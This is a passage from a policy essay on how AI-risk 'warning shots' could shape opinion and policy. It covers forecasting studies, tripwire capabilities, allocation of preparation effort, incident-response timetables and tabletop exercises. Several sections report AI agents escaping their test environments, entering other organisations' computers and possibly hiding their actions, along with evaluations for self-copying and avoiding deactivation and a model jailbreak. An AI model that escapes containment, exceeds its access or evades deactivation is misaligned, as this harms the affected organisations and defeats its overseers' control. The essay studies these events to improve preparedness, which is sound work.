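The best evidence on which disclosures might persuade people comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It covers the spring 2023 project in which 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts estimated the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At the start, the median estimate was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the worried experts.

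The participants considered a few dozen events that might happen by 2030. For each one they gave the chance that it would happen and the forecast they would make for 2100 if it did. They spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four of them. Two events came up in both forms:

| If this happens by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics' new forecast | Worried group's new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
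| Evaluators such as METR find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 20% |
| The same | 1 hour | 1.0% | 25% |
| AI kills large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 37% |
| The same | 1 hour | 1.3% | 17% |
| An event labelled "Warning shot" | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 32% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 28% |
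| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 10 minutes | 0.1% | 6% |

When sceptics had ten minutes to consider each event, the METR finding and the "Warning shot" moved their forecasts equally. When they had an hour, the deadly events moved their forecasts slightly more than the test result did. Their forecasts of 1.0% after the METR finding and 0.25% after the "Warning shot" don't show that a test result would move them more than a disaster, because one answer took an hour and the other took ten minutes.

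A safer conclusion is that the sceptics expected a credible test result to shift their views about as much as mass deaths would. That is still encouraging for anyone who would rather learn from tests, but the result is fragile. Each median comes from only 11 people, and having more time to think raised the sceptics' answer about the test fourfold.

The worried group's answers were even less stable. After ten minutes they thought the deadly events would make a catastrophe more likely, but after an hour they thought the events would make one less likely. Perhaps some people, given more time, started to think about how governments would react. Individual answers to the longer question ranged from 6% to 90%. On the METR question, several worried participants said a positive result would partly reassure them, because it would mean the tests worked.

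A dangerous test result might not bring the two sides together either. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of a sceptic, Blake, and a worried expert, Yael (both names are aliases):

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds the dangerous abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not find them by 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

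An alarming result would widen the gap between these two. They are likely to end up closer, but only because both think the abilities probably won't appear by 2030, and if they don't, Yael would worry a little less.

Full agreement may not be necessary, though. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." That person might support strong action after moving from 0.1% to 1%, even if the worried group stayed at 25%.

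The most informative event for each group was a change of mind among people it already trusted. If the named safety researchers halved their estimates, the worried group's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is just conformity, because they think participants would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. A test result may therefore persuade more people if respected sceptics have checked it.

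Nobody seems to have gone back to the 22 participants to see whether they updated as they had predicted, though the events in the study have until 2030 to happen. Rosenberg (2025) returned to the limits of this kind of collaboration in the journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The participants did poorly on the one early check that the project provided. The worried group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. For example, their median would have been 21% whether or not the United States required testing before deployment. Yet six of the 11 lowered their forecasts during the project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%.

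So people may be bad at predicting what will persuade them. The check also shows that a warning shot can make worried people less worried if they see others taking the danger seriously. Researchers could easily learn more by asking LEAP's panel how a particular test result would change their forecasts, then asking again after such a result comes out.

### Getting used to alarming results

Dozens of alarming test results may have less effect than a single one. In climate experiments on a similar problem, the cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed volunteers a town's history either as winter temperatures or as a yearly record of whether the lake had frozen. Both showed equivalent warming, but volunteers who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more.

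The effect was moderate, at 0.4 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. Further experiments suggested that yes-or-no data make a gradual trend look like a sudden change.

AI developers already publish both kinds of information. A hacking score that rises from 35% to 82% is like the temperature curve, and a declaration that a model has crossed a risk threshold is like the lake. If the climate result also applied to AI, the declarations should cause more alarm than the scores. But OpenAI raised three of its risk levels in 2025, and hardly any Americans named technology as the country's most important problem that year.

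The result might not carry over to AI, for several reasons. Most people know what a frozen lake is, but few could explain Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. The volunteers saw decades of winters at once, while people who follow AI see one model at a time. A long run without ice stands out because a lake can freeze every winter, whereas a model crosses a threshold once and the next announcement is usually about a different threshold. The experiments also measured how serious people thought the problem was, not what they would do about it.

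A closer equivalent would be a plain question that the same institute answers every year, such as whether any public model can break into a standard office network without help. Five years of "no" followed by three of "yes" might get the attention of people who ignore benchmark scores. Those who fear overreaction could fairly object that a yes-or-no answer makes gradual progress look sudden, so the institute should publish the underlying scores next to the answers.

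### Job losses

Job losses are the most gradual kind of warning. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen relative to other jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations have done much better. Layoff counts do not include young people who were never hired, and the loss does not become news on any particular day. Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or give other reasons for cuts that AI caused.

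If a large employer dismissed thousands of people in one day and said AI had replaced them, there could be a real backlash, and people who want a halt might gain allies. But legislators would most likely discuss retraining, benefits and taxes, since unemployment is no evidence that AI systems will escape human control. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly found that American growth averaging 4% or more a year until 2030 would not change the median forecast of catastrophic risk in either group they studied.

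### Where preparation could help

The June directive shows what can happen without an agreed *tripwire tied to test results*. Anthropic says that governments have no common standard for when a jailbreak should make them act. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
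- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, because eight other models could do the same thing. A score that low might have prevented the directive. But the draft sets out how companies should respond, not when a government should restrict a model or lift a restriction.

The first criterion also has a weakness. If officials always compare a model with the others on the market, the rule itself will encourage habituation, because each new model will look only slightly more dangerous than the last and no single release will seem to justify action. Choosing a fixed level of ability in advance avoids this problem, though people would still have to agree on the level.

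*Joint publication by safety institutes* would help when a company and a government disagree about a test. In June the public learned about the contents of the Amazon report mainly from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. Anthropic also said that CAISI, the American testing centre, considered Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so neither Anthropic nor CAISI was a neutral source.

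A short statement from the American and British institutes within a few days could have settled whether the jailbreak gave users anything new. The British institute had already tested the safeguards before the launch, but the directive as worded would have barred its foreign staff from using the models. Any future order of this kind should exempt allied testers. The institutes could also invite a few well-known sceptics to check their most alarming findings before publication, since sceptics say they would trust their own peers far more than safety researchers.

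*Whistleblower channels* matter because developers mostly decide which test results to disclose. Anthropic chose to disclose Mythos Preview, but another company might keep a similar model secret, especially after what happened to Fable 5. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. A good channel would also need officials with the technical skill to check a report quickly, and it should give the developer a day or two to respond in writing before the government acts, unless the danger is immediate. Amazon's report reached the government without any such procedure, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence as of the day of the directive.

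## Choosing what to prepare for

Preparation takes money and staff, so governments, companies and advocates have to choose which of the five kinds of event to prepare for. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Scenario | Evidence on likelihood | Attribution to AI | Speed | Likely first response | Main leverage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape their tests | Strong: several confirmed cases in 2026 | Easy once the developer admits it | Intrusion within days, disclosure up to four months later | The developer pauses and tightens its own controls | Reporting near misses, and conditions for restarting |
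| AI-enabled attack on essential services | Good for attacks, weak for AI's part in them | Mixed | Disruption within hours, findings about AI months later, if ever | Blame the attacker and pay for defences | Saving logs before utilities wipe equipment |
| Fatal failure of an AI system | Moderate: forecasters rank it highly, but close precedents are few | Good where recordings exist, poor in war | Deaths within minutes, suspension after days or months | Suspend or repair one product | Power to suspend, and records of use |
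| Outbreak caused with AI help | Weak: half of one panel's answers covered a 200-fold range | Very hard | Weeks to months | Emergency health measures and a dispute over the origin | Screening DNA orders |
| Alarming disclosure without physical harm | Strong for test results, unclear for mass job losses | Easy, though people dispute how dangerous the model is | Days for a test result, years for job losses | Improvised limits on access | An agreed trigger and a fast independent check |

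The best evidence is about escaped agents and alarming test results, which have done the least damage so far. The developer usually holds this evidence and decides when to release it.

### Events that harm forecasts would have missed

None of the events that most influenced AI companies and governments in 2026 would have met the usual thresholds for deaths or losses. The June directive took two Anthropic models offline over a jailbreak with no known victims. The Hugging Face breach led to a training pause, and by the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in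 which millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction.

Nobody died in any of these events, and no published estimate puts the damage from any of them near $1 billion. LEAP, Metaculus and Manifold would not have counted any of them as a harm event.

American policy was already changing before the July breach. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* covered officials' discussions in May about a formal government review of new models. By September, the White House had a voluntary version of this review that can give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

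A very harmful event can also have relatively little effect on AI policy. The American strike on an Iranian primary school reportedly killed more than 100 people, which would pass LEAP's threshold if AI targeting caused it. The strike seems to have changed AI policy much less than the breach did.

Harm forecasts are still useful to insurers and emergency planners. Someone who wants to know when companies and governments will act needs different questions, such as these for 2027:

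| Question | What counts | What settles it | What it would have caught in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system enter another organisation's computers without permission during its developer's training or tests? | Any unauthorised access, with no minimum damage. Targets that agreed to the test don't count. | A statement by the developer, the victim or a government | Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal |
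| Will a leading developer stop some frontier training for at least seven days over safety or security? | An announced stop. Maintenance and shortages of chips don't count. | The developer's statement or a regulator's filing | OpenAI's August pause |
| Will a national government order a developer to withhold, restrict or withdraw a model? | A binding order, before or after release. Requests that a company accepts don't count. | The order itself, or confirmation by either side | The June directive |
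| Will at least 3% of Americans name technology as the country's most important problem? | Any month's result | One pollster, named in advance | Possibly the alarm in September |

The rules should name the "leading developers" and provide for a small panel to decide borderline cases. They also need to allow for late disclosure. If the first question had covered the first half of 2026 and closed on 30 June, it would have resolved No the next day, but Anthropic and the Australian government later confirmed intrusions from before the deadline. Keeping the question open for six more months would have allowed both confirmations to count.

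The first question may now be too easy. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and that Meta and Google have each disclosed an escape from a test. A harder version could require an outside investigator to find that the agents hid their actions from the developer's staff.

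A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, could provide a better source for settling such questions. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents. Forecasters could predict the number of these notifications if the department published it.

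### A rule for dividing effort

A simple rule multiplies three numbers:

value of preparing = P(event) × P(policy window | event) × improvement

The improvement is how much preparation raises the chance of the response someone wants, once the window is open. If preparation raises that chance from 30% to 40%, the improvement is 0.1.

Here is an invented pair. The first event is common and mild, and the second is rare and severe:

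40% × 20% × 0.1 = 0.0080

3% × 90% × 0.3 = 0.0081

Preparing for either event adds about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of the wanted response, but the figure for the rare event assumes that it has a 3% chance of happening. If the true chance is 1%, preparing for it adds 0.27 points, and if the true chance is 9%, it adds 2.43 points. The rare event could therefore deserve a third as much effort as the other event or three times as much, and forecasts of rare AI disasters often differ by far more than that.

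The 40% estimate can be too low by at most a factor of 2.5, because no probability exceeds 100%. If the true chance of the rare event is equally likely to be 1%, 3% or 9%, its average value is 0.0117, nearly 50% higher than the common event's. This supports giving rare events some extra weight, though it depends on treating 9% as being as likely as 1%.

The other two numbers are no more reliable, since almost nobody has tested forecasts of policy windows. The rule also leaves out what the preparation costs and how much the response would achieve, although stopping an epidemic early is worth more than repairing a sandbox. The third number also depends on people's aims, which sometimes change its sign. For example, a ready-made bill to suspend frontier training is an improvement for someone who wants a halt but a setback for someone who fears overreaction.

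### Preparations that several scenarios share

Some preparations help with more than one event. Suppose that one team of investigators could serve both events in the invented pair, but that it brings only half the improvement of specialised preparation in each. Its value is

(40% × 20% × 0.05) + (3% × 90% × 0.15) ≈ 0.0081

which is the same as before. If the true chance of the rare event is 1%, the value falls to about 0.0054, and if it is 9%, it rises to about 0.0162. The highest value is now three times the lowest, compared with nine times for preparation that works only for the rare event.

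This is close to *scenario planning*, which Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends as a complement to forecasting. Planners try out a strategy in several plausible futures before asking which future is likeliest. Few strategies work in all of them, so forecasts are still necessary, but only for the choices that depend on them. The method becomes unwieldy quickly. One study that Convergence Analysis describes had 14 uncertain features of the future, which combined into more than 15 million scenarios. Five scenarios are few enough to compare by hand:

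| Preparation | Escaped agents | Cyberattack | Fatal failure | Outbreak | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators with agreed access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fast way to preserve logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Near-miss reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules for suspending and resuming | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Running essential services by hand | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
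| Better-isolated test environments | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Screening DNA orders | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The preparations in the first three rows are the safest choices because they would be useful whichever forecast turned out to be right. They also suit people with different aims, since the findings could support either a halt or a decision to leave developers alone.

DNA screening helps in only one scenario, but like manual operation it also protects against threats that don't involve AI, so its value doesn't depend much on a forecast about AI. RAND (2026) goes further and argues that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so strongly about what is coming.

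Forecasts matter most for preparations that are expensive or intrusive and have only one use. For example, keeping flagged conversations about biology for several years is certain to reduce privacy, but it helps only if somebody plans an attack. A government that puts the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.01% a year could reasonably refuse to do this, but one that puts it at 1.5% probably should not refuse.

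### Tripwires

A tripwire lets people agree on what to do if something happens, even if they disagree about how likely it is. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies this to what models can do. Its tripwires are part of "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they aren't.

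Karnofsky wants a tripwire to meet five conditions. A plausible account must connect the capability to harm, and the safeguards must be hard to put in place, because a company can just adopt an easy one immediately. The potential damage must be very high, with a substantial chance of more than $10 billion or at least a real chance of more than $100 billion. The description must be clear enough to design a test from, and the capability must be one that could arrive fairly soon. He suggests six:

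- advising a non-expert well enough to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- lifting a moderately funded state weapons programme to the level of a top expert team
- lifting a moderately funded state hacking programme to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for each person persuaded
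- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it

A large damage threshold makes sense for choosing what to prepare for, although it works badly in questions about influence. People can use it to choose which abilities to watch without waiting for the damage to happen.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest test anyone could practically run. For the first capability, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. Tests that are easier to run come first, because a model that fails a task the limit eval requires would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test could show that it is safe, so the company should assume it has the capability.

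The 2025 laboratory trial with novices came fairly close to this, but developers had released much better models by the time its results appeared. A tripwire that depends on such a trial could be months late. Companies would need an interim rule, perhaps that a model which passes all the cheap tests gets the stronger safeguards until someone completes the trial.

The proposal doesn't address enforcement, as Karnofsky acknowledges, and companies can reword a threshold as they approach it. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties don't make his reasoning wrong, but if-then commitments let development continue until a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. AI companies would prefer that arrangement, though people who want an immediate halt reject it.

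The same device could work for slower events. After 26 games about economic disruption, RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommended that governments authorise emergency payments in advance, to start when job losses pass a set level. Legislators could then settle the amount calmly, without having to agree on whether mass unemployment is likely.

### Drafts, people and a timetable

AI companies are already preparing for a policy window. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, relaying an Axios report, describes private planning at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for the aftermath of a disaster, most likely a cyberattack on banks, power or water. The companies don't expect new regulation under present conditions, but they want to influence the laws politicians would consider after a disaster. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out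 What Happens* says their planning focuses on educating Congress.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that by early August many rival plans for superintelligence were circulating in Washington, and that they differed on whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Proposals in Congress range from the AI Kill Switch Act to a ban, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, on AI that surpasses human cognition. People who want better defences or fewer restrictions need equally specific texts, or legislators will choose from what others have written.

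A drafted proposal should include the parts that politicians tend to skip when they are in a hurry: which agency acts, what evidence it needs, how a company can appeal, and when the power expires.

*Named investigators* are harder to arrange. JB Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted by Common Dreams, says that no American agency can investigate serious AI incidents. Until one can, governments could check several outside teams for conflicts of interest and sign contracts with them in advance. They should also get written agreements giving allied testers access to models. TechRadar reports that in September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until US labs had done their own testing. Britain says it has since kept its early access by working with the White House.

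A named spokesperson would help avoid contradictory statements like those after Three Mile Island. This person needs the authority to say "we don't know yet" and, if the evidence supports it, that AI was not to blame.

A response plan could then assign tasks by date:

| Period | Tasks | Who does them |
|---|---|---|
| First three days | Stop the activity, preserve logs, warn affected organisations, and publish one statement that separates facts from guesses | The developer or operator, and the official spokesperson |
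| First week | Let investigators in, say how likely it is that AI mattered, and brief legislators and allied governments | Investigators and regulators |
| First month | Publish interim findings, correct earlier statements, extend or end temporary restrictions, and open drafted proposals to debate | Investigators, ministers and legislators |

In the Hugging Face case, the public didn't learn the agents' main motive until five weeks after OpenAI's first statement, so even a month may be too short to learn what caused an incident. A proposal published in the first month should identify any clause that depends on an unconfirmed cause.

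Britain has begun work on a government plan for AI incidents. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised "robust ways for government to respond to agentic AI incidents", covering containment and support for the people affected, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*. He also expected a pending cybersecurity bill to include new rules on reporting and disclosing AI incidents. These are promises so far, but WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the most concrete result, from two pilots that used AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems.

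### What exercises have shown

RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Most of the published ones are two-hour tabletop games in which players act as officials and talk through an invented crisis.

In a game called Cyber Surprise, players act as the American president's top security advisers. They learn that China has an AI system that is rapidly fixing the flaws American spies had relied on. Cyberattacks then hit American banks and telecoms companies, and the evidence suggests China is responsible but doesn't prove it. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of six sessions, reports that many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it, even though they didn't know whether China, an AI outside its operators' control or someone else was behind the attacks.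 Players also complained that nobody had given them a playbook.

Players had similar trouble in seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger over AI. RAND found that they struggled to attribute the attacks in time, and that state officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

These findings agree, but they are weaker evidence than they look. In Cyber Surprise, the designers made the source of the attacks ambiguous, so players predictably couldn't identify it. The calls for playbooks are opinions, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether playbooks help.

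RAND could run that test by giving a playbook to a random half of the teams and comparing how many in each group make a sound decision about attribution within the two hours. If the playbook raised the share from 40% to 70%, about 42 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 84 games, which is feasible for a centre that has already run hundreds.

Other exercises have involved people who would have to respond to a real attack. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a game for members and staff of two House committees, in which AI-driven attacks on ports, railways and airports delayed American forces during a crisis over Taiwan. The participants struggled to decide which networks to defend first and how to work with the private companies that run them. In April 2026 the US Army spent half a day on a similar scenario with 14 technology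 executives. A general left with 19 points for improvement, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The Army organised the event to speed up its adoption of AI, and some of the companies taking part sell the tools it wanted, so the participants had little reason to question whether AI was the right solution.

NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise is more realistic. About 1,800 people from 34 countries spent a week defending simulated copies of their own national systems from a team of hackers. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that one of Ireland's two teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes and the other never did. A tabletop discussion can't produce measured results like these. But AI was "oddly peripheral" to the exercise.

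Banks may be the next target of AI cyberattacks. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reports that G7 finance ministers have approved tabletop drills on attacks on banks that use frontier AI.

The organisers of a tabletop exercise should decide beforehand what they want to find out. A security researcher quoted in Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* warns that groups without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". For an AI incident, organisers might usefully record how long it takes to get a developer's logs preserved, whether two agencies both think they are in charge, and how many public statements the players later have to withdraw. In at least one exercise, the incident should have a cause unrelated to AI, so that organisers can see whether players blame AI anyway.

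### Objections to relying on warning shots

One objection is that people will wait for a warning instead of acting now. This is largely right, because people who have never heard the case for larger risks may not connect a disaster to them. If an AI system killed intensive-care patients in several hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut, another a software update, and a family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, most people might have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Delay also makes AI systems harder to switch off, because hospitals and companies come to depend on them.

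So the case for acting on existing evidence doesn't depend on a warning shot. It is best to favour preparations that would be worthwhile even if no warning shot ever came, including most of those that are useful in several scenarios. A timetable for the first month after a warning shot would be useful only if one happened, but it takes little work to draw up.

*Repeated alarms reduce trust.* According to NDTV, several industry insiders believed in October 2026 that a major incident could occur within six to 12 months. If none has occurred by October 2027, people may discount the next warning. Some security professionals already think the worst cases are far-fetched.

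People who give warnings can limit this problem by stating a probability, saying what would count as the predicted event, and publishing their misses. Someone who correctly gives a disaster a 30% chance each year should expect three years in a row without one about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%). An audience that heard "30%" can understand this instead of remembering a false alarm, as it would if it had heard "soon". Saying plainly when an incident is minor also helps, as with the false tip that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police.

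Crises produce bad law. *After the AI Crash* (2026) predicts that if AI investment causes a financial crash, Congress will scramble for an agenda and drop broader reforms in favour of quick action. The June directive shows that officials can also act hastily without Congress.

Preparing good laws in advance, the usual answer to the risk of bad emergency laws, is only partly convincing, since many of the Patriot Act's provisions also had supporters before the attacks of 2001. A draft law is safer if its drafters publish it early, so that opponents can find its faults before people are frightened. An expiry date also helps, because it forces legislators to vote again after investigators have reported. People who want a permanent halt to AI development may dislike expiry dates, but the same rule would protect them against emergency laws they oppose.

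The most serious objection is that advocates may exploit a tragedy or be tempted to provoke one. Grieving families can fairly resent people who arrive with a bill they wrote years earlier. Advocates can reduce the offence by waiting for evidence that AI was involved and by asking the families before using their stories. But if companies are already briefing Congress, advocates who stay silent give them an advantage.

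Someone tempted to provoke an incident would probably do it quietly, for example by not reporting a flaw, or by letting a weak system fail because the failure would be instructive. The allocation rule counts only what preparation adds once an event has happened, and leaves out the people the event would hurt. It could therefore seem to encourage provocation, since doubling the chance of the rare event from 3% to 6% doubles the calculated value of preparing for it. Anyone who uses the rule should also try to reduce the chance of the event, and should report a dangerous flaw immediately, even if fixing it prevents the warning shot.
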